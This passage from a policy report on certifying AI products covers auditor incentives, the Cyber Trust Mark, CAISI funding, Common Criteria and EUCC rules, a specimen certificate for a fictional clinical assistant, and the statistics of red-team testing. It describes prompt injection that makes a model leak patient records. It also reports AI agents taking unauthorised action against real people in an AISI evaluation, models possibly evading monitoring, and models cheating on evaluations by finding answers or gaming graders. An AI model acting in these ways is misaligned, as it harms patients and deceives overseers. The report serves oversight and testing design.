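Under the new terms, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as compliant. If that reduction applied equally to the particulate figures, a clean report would raise confidence in compliance to about 80%. The plants also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts. Auditors who worked in both groups also reported more truthfully when the plant did not pay them. This suggests that the old system was corrupting ordinary auditors and that replacing a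 few dishonest ones would not have fixed the problem.

The treated plants got random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements together, so the experiment does not show which change mattered most. An AI scheme that copied only one of them might get much less of the benefit. Random assignment would be harder to arrange for AI, because few organisations can test frontier models well, and a laboratory picked at random from a list of four may not be suited to testing a medical product. Central payment and repeat tests seem easier to copy.

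### A label without products

The US Cyber Trust Mark shows that a government may also decide it does not trust the private bodies it relies on. The mark is a voluntary cybersecurity label, owned by the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), for consumer internet of things (IoT) devices such as smart cameras and thermostats. Private "label administrators" will decide which products may carry the mark, based on tests by recognised laboratories, and a lead administrator recommends the standards and test procedures.

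The Biden administration announced the mark in July 2023, and the FCC adopted the framework in March 2024. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *FCC Proposes Overly Complex IoT Cybersecurity Labeling Program* reports an industry coalition's warning that the proposed system was too complicated, costly and untested, and might discourage companies from using it.

In December 2024 the FCC conditionally approved a first group of label administrators and chose UL Solutions, a large American testing company, to lead them. The commission paused the programme the following June. It was concerned that UL belonged to a joint venture with a Chinese firm and had testing sites in China (Neenan, 2026). UL stepped down on December 19, 2025. Another administrator, CTIA Certification, had already left in August, according to an FCC notice.

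The FCC had to choose a new lead administrator, and in April 2026 it picked the ioXt Alliance, an American non-profit that certifies connected devices. The FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Selects ioXt Alliance* (2026) sets out demanding terms. The government pays nothing, and ioXt may not bill any agency for its work. The label administrators share the lead administrator's reasonable costs, and ioXt "accepts the risk of loss". The label administrators have presumably had expenses since 2024 without earning anything from labels, but new organisations are still willing to join. The FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Announces Conditionally Approved Cybersecurity Label Administrators* (2026) added two in August and invited more applications.

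As of early December 2026, more than three years after the announcement, no product carries the mark. *FCC Moves to Implement IoT Labeling Cyber Trust Mark Program*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that the required security controls, testing methods and public registry are still unsettled. The FCC asked for comments on October 27, and Commissioner Olivia Trusty, who now leads the work, aims to get labels onto products in 2027. *FCC to propose regulations for Cyber Trust Mark IoT labeling program* (Geller, 2026) reports that the notice was due in the Federal Register on November 23, which would keep comments open until about December 23. One question for commenters is what should happen when an administrator withdraws.

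An AI scheme should settle that question, and which business ties disqualify a tester, before it opens. UL's Chinese operations were publicly known when the FCC selected it, and a rule written in advance might have saved a year. AI testing laboratories will have awkward ties too, because many people who can test frontier models have worked for the developers, and some testing organisations depend on the developers for free access or contracts.

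The Wiley alert also points out that the FCC declined to shield participants from lawsuits, so a company that displays the mark is making a security claim that a customer could later use against it in court. This risk would deter some makers of weak products, but also some cautious makers of good ones.

### Who would assess AI models under current proposals

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published on the day of the June executive order, proposes combining government testing with private assessment. Once CAISI had enough staff and expertise, the most capable models would have to go through its evaluation before public release. CAISI would examine a model's capabilities and safeguards and recommend changes, but it could not block release. The developer would publish the findings and explain how it had responded.

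Large developers would also hire an independent auditor every year to check that they followed the safety rules. Organisations approved by CAISI would make separate technical assessments, with progress toward AI that improves itself as an early priority. OpenAI calls this approval "certification" of the assessors, although it is accreditation in the sense used here. CAISI could give the assessors grants, which would help new ones get started.

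The blueprint concerns severe risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and does not propose a seal for buyers. Under it, a developer could release a model without penalty if CAISI missed its legal deadline for an evaluation. That is a reasonable protection against a slow regulator, but a seal could not be granted the same way. If a developer received one because the laboratory was busy, the health ministry would learn nothing about the model from it, so the developer would have to wait for the result before getting a seal.

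OpenAI also wants federal agencies to stop using frontier systems that have not had a recognised safety evaluation. It wants those evaluations to cover the system as deployed, with its safeguards on. A similar purchasing rule made FIPS 140 commercially important. The rule OpenAI proposes would give developers a reason to get tested even if no foreign buyer had heard of the scheme, and testing the deployed system would produce results about the version customers use.

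OpenAI has a stake in how strict its future examiner is. Given the Gujarat results, the annual audit is the weakest part of the plan, because the developer would "retain" the auditor. The blueprint also does not specify who would choose or pay the CAISI-approved assessors.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) addresses this weakness by proposing a federal clearinghouse that would accredit AI auditors against minimum standards and support them with fees it collects from companies that opt in. It would also assign auditors to audits, so a developer could not shop for a lenient one. Of the current AI proposals, this is the closest to the Gujarat reforms, though a scheme would also need repeat tests to catch auditors who were lazy or wrong.

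Voluntary fees leave developers some leverage over auditors. One developer could not punish an auditor for a bad report, but several large ones could withdraw together and take away most of the budget. Multi-year fee commitments would reduce this risk.

The Federation's other reason for relying on private auditors is that recent Supreme Court decisions have, it argues, weakened the independence and expertise of federal agencies, which will make it harder for them to provide neutral oversight. If that is right, it is also a reason not to let CAISI decide every verdict alone. A federal clearinghouse would face some of the same political pressure, but an official would find it harder to change the results of several outside laboratories than to change one internal report.

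Connecticut's Senate Bill 5 includes a smaller trial, a pilot of independent verification organizations, which are private bodies that check AI systems under government oversight. Supporters hope that verifiers will compete to develop better tests, which legislators could not write into a statute. But competition can also reward the verifier that is easiest to satisfy, so the quality of verification depends heavily on whether the state checks the verifiers' work.

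Some certification proposals add a legal benefit. California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have given certified developers a defence against certain injury lawsuits. Like loans or faster export licences, this defence would encourage more developers to seek certificates for unsound models. It could also leave injured customers worse off than if the developer had no certificate.

Developers can already buy private certificates for how they manage AI. The international standard ISO/IEC 42001 covers who is responsible for risks, how staff assess them and what happens after an incident. Anthropic announced its certificate in January 2025, and other large AI companies have one too. An accredited certifier examines the company's procedures but does not test whether someone could make the model leak patient records.

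AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents from the start-up Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, is closer to a product test. It requires regular technical testing as well as an audit of procedures, and it is paired with insurance. An insurer that pays out when a certified agent fails has a financial reason not to pass bad agents, which an auditor on a flat fee lacks. The strength of that incentive depends on the policy's limits and exclusions, and a foreign hospital may have no claim on a policy that covers the American seller.

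### What CAISI could afford

CAISI is small for any of these roles. IFP puts CAISI's current budget at about $15 million a year, made up of a $10 million appropriation and half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a government technology fund. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* estimates that an enlarged institute would need $67 million to $155 million a year, roughly four to ten times as much. Setting it up would cost another $155 million to $275 million. The plan includes 80 to 150 technical staff and a highly secure computing facility, which the institute would need to hold developers' model weights safely.

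Other estimates fall in the same region or below it.

| Budget for CAISI | Million dollars a year |
|---|---|
| Current (IFP) | 15 |
| Limited version (IFP) | 26 |
| White House request for fiscal year 2027 | 27 |
| Version able to carry out all its AI Action Plan tasks (IFP) | 84 |
| Enlarged institute (Federation of American Scientists) | 67–155 |

Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsors a bill to establish CAISI in law, thinks it needs close to $100 million, according to FedScoop. The White House's science director also supports giving it more resources. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House committee approved the bill in June. A permanent legal basis would make it harder for a commerce secretary to redefine the institute again. CAISI's funding is less certain. The Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight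 in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* reports that negotiations continue and that the government's stopgap funding expires on December 11.

None of these estimates includes money for certifying products. They cover national security evaluations, standards, research and advice to the government, so certification would need extra public funding unless developers paid fees.

No one appears to have published the cost of certifying a frontier model, but IFP's staffing figures allow a rough estimate. IFP estimates that each technical employee costs about $350,000 a year, including overheads. If one certificate takes six people two months, or one person-year, testing one model for each of the 33 groups on the government's export list would cost about $11.6 million, more than three quarters of CAISI's current budget. If each developer released four versions a year that needed a new test, the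 cost would be about $46 million. Computing would add to these costs, and better automated tests could reduce them a lot.

Government validation looks much more affordable. Developers would pay for the 132 tests through a central pool, and CAISI would repeat a tenth of them, the minimum share that Energy Star's certification bodies retest. The repeats would take about 13 person-years, or $4.6 million, plus the cost of reading the laboratories' reports. CAISI could choose some of the retests at random and aim others at laboratories that rarely fail anyone.

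CAISI should probably keep the few tests that need classified knowledge and leave tests for prompt injection, data leaks and reliability to accredited laboratories. The FIPS 140 queue suggests that certificates could still be delayed if Congress funded too few reviewers. But private certification would save only part of the modest cost of review, and it would remove the government's signature, which is the main advantage of a government seal over the private certificates that developers can already buy.

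## Writing what the certificate claims and when it lapses

The certificate needs to make a claim that a laboratory could find to be false. "This model is safe" is not such a claim, because it doesn't specify which harms count, who might cause them, how the buyer has set up the model, or how many failures would be too many. Two competent laboratories could test the same model and disagree about whether it is safe without either making a mistake.

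The institute can turn the health ministry's worry about patient records into a narrower claim. It defines the attacker as someone who can get text into a document that the model reads, such as a referral letter, but who cannot log in to the hospital's system. It defines a failure as the system sending data from a patient's record to a recipient whom the staff did not choose. It then fixes the system's setup, the share of attacks that may succeed, and how confident the testers must be in that figure. The resulting claim might be "in this setup, no more than 1% of such attacks succeed, with 95% confidence". This covers far less than "safe", but a laboratory can test it and the ministry can compare it with its own needs.

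Common Criteria (2022), the main international standard for evaluating the security of computer products, warns that an evaluation is meaningful only in relation to the properties the evaluators examined and the methods they used. The newest edition, ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026), repeats this warning.

### Choosing what to promise

A certificate needs different numbers for security and reliability. Reliability concerns ordinary use, so an average is informative. If the model gives a wrong drug dose in 0.4% of typical questions, the ministry can expect about one error in 250. The same 0.4% is much less reassuring as the success rate of hidden instructions, because an attacker can keep trying. If attempts are independent, someone who plants 500 documents containing such instructions has an 87% chance of at least one success. A security claim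 should also state how hard the testers tried to break the system. Common Criteria measures this as attack potential, which combines the attacker's expertise, resources and motivation with the time available.

The certificate could cover the model alone, the whole system the hospital uses, or the developer's practices. The model alone is easiest to identify, but it cannot leak anything until someone connects it to the records and gives it a way to send messages. The deployed system includes those connections, the filters around the model, and the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before the user's first message). The ministry cares about this whole system, but thousands of customers will each set theirs up differently, and an institute cannot test them all.

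A plain pass is easy to understand, and a purchasing officer can require it in a tender. But it gives developers little reason to do better than the pass mark. Grades reward improvement but can exaggerate small differences. If the top grade ends at 1%, models that leak in 0.9% and 1.1% of tests get different grades, although the difference may be due to chance. Printing the measured result beside a single pass mark largely avoids both problems.

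An institute could also certify models by rank, such as the most secure tenth. This is useful when nobody knows what failure rate is achievable. However, the best model in a weak field may still leak records, and a ranking goes out of date whenever a competitor releases a new model. An absolute threshold suits a hospital better, and the institute can tighten it for new applicants as models improve. For reliability, the claim may still usefully include whether the model makes fewer dosing errors than the hospital's nurses make now.

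### How Common Criteria builds a claim

Agencies from twelve countries, including the NSA and NIST, contributed to the 2022 edition of Common Criteria. The standard provides a catalogue of requirements and a method for assembling them into a claim about one product. The method uses three main concepts.

The *target of evaluation* is what the laboratory examines. It can be a whole product, several products or a small part of one, such as a database application without the software customers use to access it. Its configuration is also fixed. An operating system has many settings, for example, but the target may include only a few combinations of them, each of which must meet the requirements. The standard allows this flexibility provided that nobody presents the evaluation of a part as an evaluation of the whole. For an AI product, the description of the target would have to specify the model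 version, system prompt, tools, permissions and filters.

A *protection profile* sets out the security requirements for a type of product rather than a single product. Groups of buyers can write them. For instance, several health ministries could write a joint profile for assistants that read patient records, listing the threats, the protections they want and what the hospital must do.

A *security target* is the corresponding document for one product, and the developer normally writes it. The laboratory first checks whether the protections described in the security target would counter the threats listed there, then whether the product has those protections.

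The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024), which set up the EU's Common Criteria scheme (EUCC), lets an applicant define its own security target, so a developer may not need a protection profile. This is a weakness because the developer can choose the requirements its product is assessed against, and a buyer who sees only the seal may not realise how easy they were to meet. An AI scheme should require a published profile for each type of use, which would also let buyers compare two certificates directly.

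Common Criteria also offers a partial answer to the problem of thousands of different deployments. A smart card is a chip with software on top, and the two often come from different companies. One laboratory evaluates the chip, and whoever evaluates the finished card reuses those results and concentrates on the software. An institute could similarly certify a model in a standard setup, and a second, cheaper evaluation could cover a product that a hospital supplier builds on it.

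This layered method assumes that the software does not modify the chip. A supplier that adds only a system prompt and a record viewer would likewise leave the model unmodified. If the supplier retrained the model on a hospital's notes, the laboratory would have to test the altered model from the beginning.

### Why a high assurance level does not mean a more secure product

Part 5 of Common Criteria (2022) defines seven evaluation assurance levels, from EAL1 to EAL7. At EAL1, evaluators test the product against its specification and search public sources for known weaknesses, which they can do without the developer's help. At EAL4, they also examine the design and the source code behind the security functions. EAL4 is the highest level developers can likely afford for a product they have already built. EAL7 requires mathematical descriptions of the design, which is currently practical only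 for products with very narrow security functions.

The level therefore measures how thoroughly evaluators checked the product's claims, not how much the product claims to do. A product that promises very little can earn a higher level than one with much broader protections whose maker paid for a shorter examination.

Levels have some bearing on security, because evaluators at higher levels also simulate stronger attackers. A product must resist attackers with "basic" potential at EAL2 and EAL3, and "high" potential at EAL6 and EAL7. If two products have the same security target and setup, a buyer has good reason to prefer the one with the higher level.

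Windows 2000 shows the risk of looking only at a certificate's assurance level. It was certified at EAL4 in 2002 against a protection profile that assumed well-managed, non-hostile users and excluded determined attacks by hostile outsiders. In August 2003, the Blaster worm spread online through a flaw in Windows 2000 and Windows XP. The certificate was accurate, but it did not cover a threat that many buyers faced.

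Evaluators can also miss a flaw in what they examine. In *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack* (2017), Matúš Nemec and colleagues showed that a code library in chips from the German company Infineon generated weak encryption keys. Some of the affected devices were certified at EAL5 or above, and the flaw had been present since at least 2012. Estonia had to suspend the digital certificates on about 750,000 national identity cards.

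### Certifying how a company manages AI

Several large AI developers already hold certificates for ISO/IEC 42001, which avoids most questions about product versions because it covers a company's procedures. The company decides which parts of its business to include, selects controls from a list in the standard, and explains why it leaves any out. Certificates normally last three years, with a surveillance audit every year.

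A management-system certificate has the advantage that it can stay valid when a company releases a new model. A company with a good process for handling reports of new attacks will probably repair its next model faster too. But two certified companies can accept very different levels of risk. The international rules for management-system certifiers forbid companies to put the certification mark on a product or use it in a way that implies the product itself conforms. A foreign buyer who sees "ISO-certified AI" in a brochure may well think the product conforms anyway.

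Buyers also have many labels to tell apart. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) cites a dataset of more than 1,400 AI and AI-related standards. A certificate should therefore name the exact requirements and their version, because buyers can't tell from "certified" alone which requirements a model met.

### Assurance levels for AI audits

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of frontier developers. As with Common Criteria, the levels describe confidence in the conclusion, so an auditor could in principle reach a high-assurance conclusion that a company's safeguards are very poor.

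The levels differ mainly in how much access auditors have. At AAL-1 they mostly use an API, the interface through which outside software sends requests to a model. At higher levels they see progressively more of the model's internals and the company's records.

| Level | Usual duration | Access | What auditors could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | API access to several versions, with safety filters on or off; some internal information; the company's written statements | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
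| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Partial access to model internals; samples of training and test logs; incident records; interviews across the company | Problems in areas they did not sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models, training data and relevant decisions; continuous monitoring | Tampering with the monitoring itself; compromised hardware | Several million dollars a year |
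| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records; hardware tests; inspections at short notice by several independent teams | Completely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-1 was achievable immediately and expected AAL-2 to be ready by mid-2026. They thought the two highest levels might be feasible in 2027 if serious investment began soon. They call their cost estimates very uncertain, but the range for AAL-1 is consistent with the roughly $350,000 per certificate calculated earlier from IFP's staffing figures.

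These audits cover the whole company, including systems it uses only internally, so a health ministry would not need everything in them. Treaty-grade proof that a developer has no secret training runs would do little to help it judge how a model handles referral letters. For a product seal, AAL-1 access might be enough for most of the testing. AAL-2 adds an important check that the model on sale is the one the auditors examined. Without that check, the audit report could be accurate but describe a different model from the one the ministry's hospitals receive.

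### What should end or interrupt a certificate

Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion about an AI system may become misleading within days or weeks. They want each finding to list its assumptions and to lapse automatically when an important one stops being true. The EUCC already contains detailed rules of this kind for other products. It has applied since February 2025, and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, describes it as voluntary on its page *EUCC Certification Scheme*.

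The EUCC's basic rule requires anything sold under a certificate to be "strictly identical" to the certified product. Taken alone, that rule would mean a product lost its coverage when the developer fixed a security hole, so the European Commission added procedures for changes. The developer reports each change and its likely effect, and the certifier decides whether the change is minor or major. If it is minor, the certificate continues and the certifier publishes a maintenance report. If it is major, the laboratory evaluates the product again, reusing earlier results that still apply.

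*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025) defined the boundary more clearly by treating a change as major if it *may* reduce the assurance in the certificate. Several minor changes can add up to a major one, and even a narrow bug fix can count as major because its effects are hard to predict.

Developers can speed up repairs by having their patching procedure assessed along with the product. They then have five working days to report each patch or submit it for review:

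- If the patch affects only functions outside the target of evaluation, the developer reports it and the certificate stays the same.
- If it makes a minor change of a kind agreed in advance, the laboratory reviews it and the certifier updates the certificate.
- If it repairs a confirmed vulnerability with critical effects, the developer can release it immediately while the laboratory re-evaluates the product.

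This would work quite well for the software around an AI model. A new screen layout could fall outside the target, and an extra entry in a filter's list of blocked addresses could be a change agreed in advance. New model weights should always count as a major change. Engineers can often trace which functions a change to ordinary code affects, but retraining a model to refuse one attack may alter its behaviour elsewhere. A new tool or wider permissions should also count as major, since either could give an attacker another way to get data out. Changes to the system prompt are harder to classify, because a single sentence might matter a lot. An institute could agree in advance on parts that customers may edit, such as the hospital's name and opening hours, and retest when any other part of the prompt changes.

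A certificate can also become outdated without any change to the product, because attackers learn new techniques. If someone reports a possible vulnerability in an EUCC product, the developer must record it and analyse its impact. If the flaw probably affects the certified claim, the developer sends the certifier a report and proposes a remedy if one exists. If the flaw is exploitable under the certificate's assumptions and the developer cannot repair it, the certifier must withdraw the certificate.

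An AI scheme would have to adapt that last rule. Every current language model probably follows some hidden instruction occasionally, and no developer can fully fix this, so applying the rule literally could end every certificate. A better test would be whether attacks succeed more often than the certificate allows. If it allows a 1% success rate, one successful attack would not breach it, but a newly published method that works half the time would.

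Certifiers cannot rely on developers to report every problem. EU countries' certification authorities must sample at least 4% of certificates each year and have the products reviewed. A hosted AI model is much easier to check than a smart card, because a laboratory can send it attacks at any time. Suppose the laboratory sends 1,000 attacks a month and raises an alarm at ten successes. A model with a true leak rate of 0.4% would cause a false alarm in fewer than 1% of months, while one whose rate had risen to 2% would almost certainly trigger the alarm. The laboratory should use fresh attacks, because the developer could train the model to resist repeated ones.

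When a problem needs time to resolve, an EUCC certifier can suspend the certificate for up to 42 days, and national authorities can extend this to a year in total. The developer must then stop advertising the certification, tell its customers about the suspension and publish the reason, apart from details that would help attackers. It must also stop advertising the certification when the certificate expires or the certifier withdraws it.

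Common Criteria lets a developer respond to a new vulnerability by rewriting the security target so that the claim no longer covers it. For example, a company whose model obeys instructions hidden in X-ray images could get a new certificate for text only. This is legitimate, but buyers need to know that the claim has narrowed. The EUCC label has a QR code that links to the certificate's current validity and, where applicable, the history of the product's earlier certificates. An AI registry should also show a model's earlier certificates.

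EUCC certificates normally last at most five years, which is far too long for a frontier model. Six months would be a reasonable starting point, though the monthly tests and the rules on changes would protect buyers more than the expiry date would.

### A specimen certificate

The certificate below is for an invented product, Merrow 2 Clinical, from an invented company, Halvern AI. Its headings largely follow the contents the European Commission requires for EUCC certificates, with additions for AI.

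| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Certificate | No. 2027-014, issued March 1, 2027; current status in the public register |
| Requirements | Protection profile for clinical document assistants, version 1.2 |
| Responsible bodies | An accredited laboratory ran the tests; the national safety institute reviewed them and signed |
| Product | Merrow 2 Clinical, model version of February 3, 2027, hosted by Halvern |
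| Configuration | System prompt 7; input filter 12 switched on; can read one ward's records and send messages; no web access |
| Claim | The system resists hidden instructions, in documents it reads, to send patient data to a recipient whom staff did not choose |
| Threshold | At most 1% of attacks in the institute's unpublished test set succeed, and expert attackers find no method that works in more than 5% of tries |
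| Result | 12 of 3,000 attacks succeeded (0.4%); four experts worked for 15 days, and their best method worked in 2% of tries |
| Confidence | 95% that the success rate for attacks like those in the test set is below 0.65%; no figure for methods that the experts did not find |
| Access | API, safeguards on and off; design documents; check that the hosted model matches the tested one |
| Exclusions | Medical accuracy; misuse by staff; theft of servers; images and audio; languages other than English and Spanish; retrained versions |
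| Expiry | August 31, 2027 |
| Triggers for retesting | New weights; new tools or permissions; a new filter; changes to locked parts of the system prompt |
| Triggers for suspension | Ten or more successes in a monthly check of 1,000 attacks; a new attack method that works in more than 5% of tries |

Halvern's marketing department could misrepresent this certificate without inventing anything. "Government-certified safe AI" mentions the government's signature but omits what was certified. "Merrow is certified" would seem to cover a cheaper version and a consumer app that the laboratory never saw. "Certified for hospitals" would lead many buyers to assume that someone had checked the drug doses, which the certificate expressly excludes. The most tempting slogan might be "99.6% secure", which presents a result about single attacks as a general promise, even though an attacker who tried 500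 documents would probably succeed at least once.

EUCC applicants must agree to advertise a certificate only within its stated scope. An AI institute could go further by supplying the only sentence sellers may use, such as, "An independent laboratory tested the February 3, 2027 version of Merrow 2 Clinical for resistance to hidden instructions; see the register for limits and current status." Halvern would dislike this wording but could still use it in a tender.

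The ministry could also invalidate the result for its own hospitals, even if Halvern did nothing wrong. If its technicians gave the assistant web access, the register would still list the certificate as valid, but the laboratory never tested that setup. Common Criteria advises buyers to check three things before relying on an evaluation: that the threats in the security target match their own, that their environment meets its assumptions, and that their staff follow the developer's instructions. A hospital whose doctors write their notes in Portuguese would fail the first check for Merrow 2 Clinical.

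## Testing a closed model

Halvern AI, the fictional company that makes Merrow 2 Clinical, keeps the model's weights on its own servers, so the laboratory has to test Merrow through Halvern's systems and sees only what Halvern agrees to show. Much of the audit procedure is meant to make the result trustworthy despite that dependence.

### Application and secure access

Halvern applies by naming the protection profile, the model version and the setup it wants certified. The institute logs the application immediately, so Halvern cannot abandon a test that is going badly and start again with a clean record.

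The two sides then sign an agreement, and its most important term is who controls the report. METR, a research institute in Berkeley that evaluates frontier models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release under a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's (2026) report before publication. METR understood informally that they would check only for confidential information, and METR changed no conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. A certification agreement should limit Halvern's review to trade secrets and set a deadline for that review.

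Halvern also needs protection, since a tester with deep access could leak its methods or misuse a version of the model that lacks safeguards. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) recommend precautions that other industries already use, such as accounts that expire automatically, logs of everything testers do, and rooms on the company's premises for reading sensitive documents.

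The laboratory must also protect outsiders from the tests. The *Incident Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes a hacking evaluation there in July 2026, in which AI agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. The institute had given the agents open internet access and switched off some safety filters. Merrow should work in an imitation hospital with invented patients and a mail server that delivers nothing outside the test.

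### Fixing the exact version

Halvern could run several versions under the name "Merrow 2 Clinical", or loosen a filter without changing the weights. Brundage and colleagues call this configuration drift. They point out that a developer can also change which model answers a request, and may do so only for some users or at certain times of day.

Halvern therefore computes a *hash* of the weights, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one number in the file. The laboratory records the hash with the rest of the setup. Halvern must keep this version available and unchanged until the institute decides, and preferably for as long as the certificate lasts, so that the tests can be repeated. The laboratory can't see which file Halvern hashed, but secure hardware could fix this weakness.

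### What the laboratory tests

The laboratory starts with capability tests, because an incompetent model can pass a security test. If Merrow cannot operate the hospital's messaging tool, it will never send a patient's record to a stranger, even if someone hides an instruction to do so. So the laboratory first confirms that Merrow can find a record, summarise it and send the summary to the right colleague.

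The laboratory then tests the model's safeguards by running its unpublished set of 3,000 attacks, while four experts look for methods outside the set. It also repeats some attacks with the input filter off. If the success rate jumps from 0.4% to 30%, nearly all the protection comes from the filter. CAISI has relevant experience. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026) lists, among CAISI's evaluations, tests of how well frontier models resist new attacks on agents.

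Reliability tests check whether the product still does its job with the safeguards on. A filter that blocked every message would prevent every leak, but nurses would soon stop using the product. The laboratory should give Merrow a few thousand ordinary tasks, based on real referral letters with the patients' details removed, and count how many it completes. If Halvern also wanted a claim about drug doses, which the specimen certificate excludes, pharmacists would have to mark the answers.

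### Repairs, retest and decision

When the testers find a fault, they give Halvern the details and a deadline for repairing it. Buyers then get a better product, as they do with cryptographic modules. CEPA, a transatlantic policy think tank, reports that AISI found more than a dozen weaknesses in GPT-5 that would have let users develop biological weapons, and that all were fixed before release.

The retest, like the monthly checks, should use new attacks of the same kind, plus a sample from every other category in case the repair broke something else. Allowing one round of repairs seems fair. After that, Halvern should have to apply again, and the register should record the new application as another attempt.

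The laboratory then sends its results to the institute, whose reviewers repeat some of the attacks and decide whether Merrow passes. The institute publishes a report either way. The report gives the same details as the specimen certificate, plus the faults that Halvern repaired, but it can leave out details that would help an attacker.

A plausible timetable, starting after both sides have signed the agreement, would be:

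| Stage | Working days |
|---|---|
| Set up accounts and the imitation hospital; record the version | 3 |
| Run capability, attack and reliability tests in parallel | 15 |
| Halvern repairs faults | 10 |
| Retest with new attacks | 5 |
| Institute reviews, decides and reports | 7 |
| **Total** | **40** |

Forty working days is about two months. The 30 days in the June White House order include about 21 working days, enough for the first round of tests and a short report but not for repairs and a retest. Some industry officials had wanted 14 days, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. A 14-day limit would end the experts' search after about a week.

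Thirty days would still be long by recent standards. Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators usually get only days with a model. AISI and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deceptive behaviour, each had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

A commercial certificate does not have to be issued within the 30 days, because the government's early access serves national security and a certificate can come after release. Halvern could launch Merrow without one and add it a month or two later, losing only the customers who would not wait.

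### What testers can learn through an interface

Charnock and colleagues distinguish three depths of access. With *black-box* access, testers send prompts and read the outputs, sometimes including the model's written reasoning. *Grey-box* access adds some internal information, such as the probability the model gives to each possible next word. *White-box* access covers everything inside the model, including its activations (the numbers it computes while working), and lets testers retrain it.

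| What the ministry might want to know | Access the laboratory needs |
|---|---|
| How often do known attacks succeed? | Interface to the finished product |
| How much does the filter contribute? | Interface, with the filter on and off |
| Did the model refuse a task or fail at it? | Interface that also shows the model's written reasoning |
| Could retraining bring out a hidden ability? | Permission to retrain the model |
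| Do customers get the tested version? | Halvern's internal records, or secure hardware |
| Does the model have a secret trigger? | Model internals, and even these may not settle it |

An interface is therefore enough for most of Merrow's certificate, but not for broader claims about how a model might behave when unmonitored. METR had unusually good access to GPT-5.6 Sol, including its raw reasoning and a version without safeguards. Even so, METR concluded that this kind of evaluation cannot rule out that models are simply learning to evade their developer's monitoring. It would need deep access to OpenAI's internal systems to do so.

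### How many trials are enough

Suppose a model fails a proportion *p* of the time and the trials are independent. Its chance of getting through *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the upper bound is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

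| Trials, all without failure | 95% upper bound on failure rate | Chance of this record if the true rate is 1% | Chance if the true rate is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 37% | 90% |
| 300 | 1% | 5% | 74% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.004% | 37% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | Practically zero | 5% |

A seller who advertises 100 tests without a failure has shown very little, because a model that leaks records in one attack out of 100 would still pass all 100 tests more than a third of the time.

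Three hundred trials without a failure would be enough to support Merrow's 1% threshold, at a tenth of the cost of 3,000. But a test that short often fails good models. A model with a true failure rate of 0.4%, well within the threshold, would get through 300 trials without a failure only 30% of the time. Running 3,000 trials lets more sound models pass without letting more unsound ones through. The laboratory can allow up to 20 failures and still be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%. The model with a 0.4% rate then passes about 99% of the time, while one with a 1% rate passes less than 4% of the time.

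### Related prompts and adaptive attackers

These calculations assume that each trial provides new information. Test sets often violate this assumption because rewording an attack is much easier than inventing one. If the 3,000 attacks consisted of 100 ideas with 30 wordings each, a model that resisted one wording would probably resist most of the other 29.

A standard correction divides the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of wordings per idea and *r* is the correlation between their results. With 30 wordings and a correlation of 0.5, the 3,000 attacks count as about 194 independent ones. Even if none succeeded, the upper bound would be about 1.5%, too high for Merrow's certificate. The 0.65% bound on the specimen certificate holds only if Merrow's test set contains 3,000 independent attacks. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues,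 2026) recommends calculating the uncertainty by resampling whole tasks and contexts, which accounts for this correlation.

The average can also hide a serious weakness. Merrow's 12 leaks might come from 12 unrelated ideas, or from 12 of the 30 wordings of one idea. The overall rate is 0.4% either way, but in the second case an attacker who discovers that idea will succeed 40% of the time. This is why the specimen certificate has a separate limit for the best single method.

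Real attackers make the problem worse because they try an attack, study the reply, improve the attack and keep whatever works, rather than choosing attacks at random. An attacker could open an account with Halvern, practise for a week and send the hospital only the finished attack. The 0.4% success rate is almost useless for estimating that attacker's chances.

For such attackers, the effort needed to bypass the safeguards is a better measure. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* found that the safeguards of every system AISI tested could be bypassed. But the time its experts needed to find a general method rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold increase. A pass-or-fail result would not have shown this progress, so Merrow's certificate reports how many experts tried and for how long.

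### Models that cheat on tests

CAISI has found that models sometimes score well without doing the task. For *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman searched CAISI's old test records for two kinds of cheating. In *solution contamination*, the model finds the answer somewhere it shouldn't, such as an online walkthrough. In *grader gaming*, it exploits a gap in the scoring.

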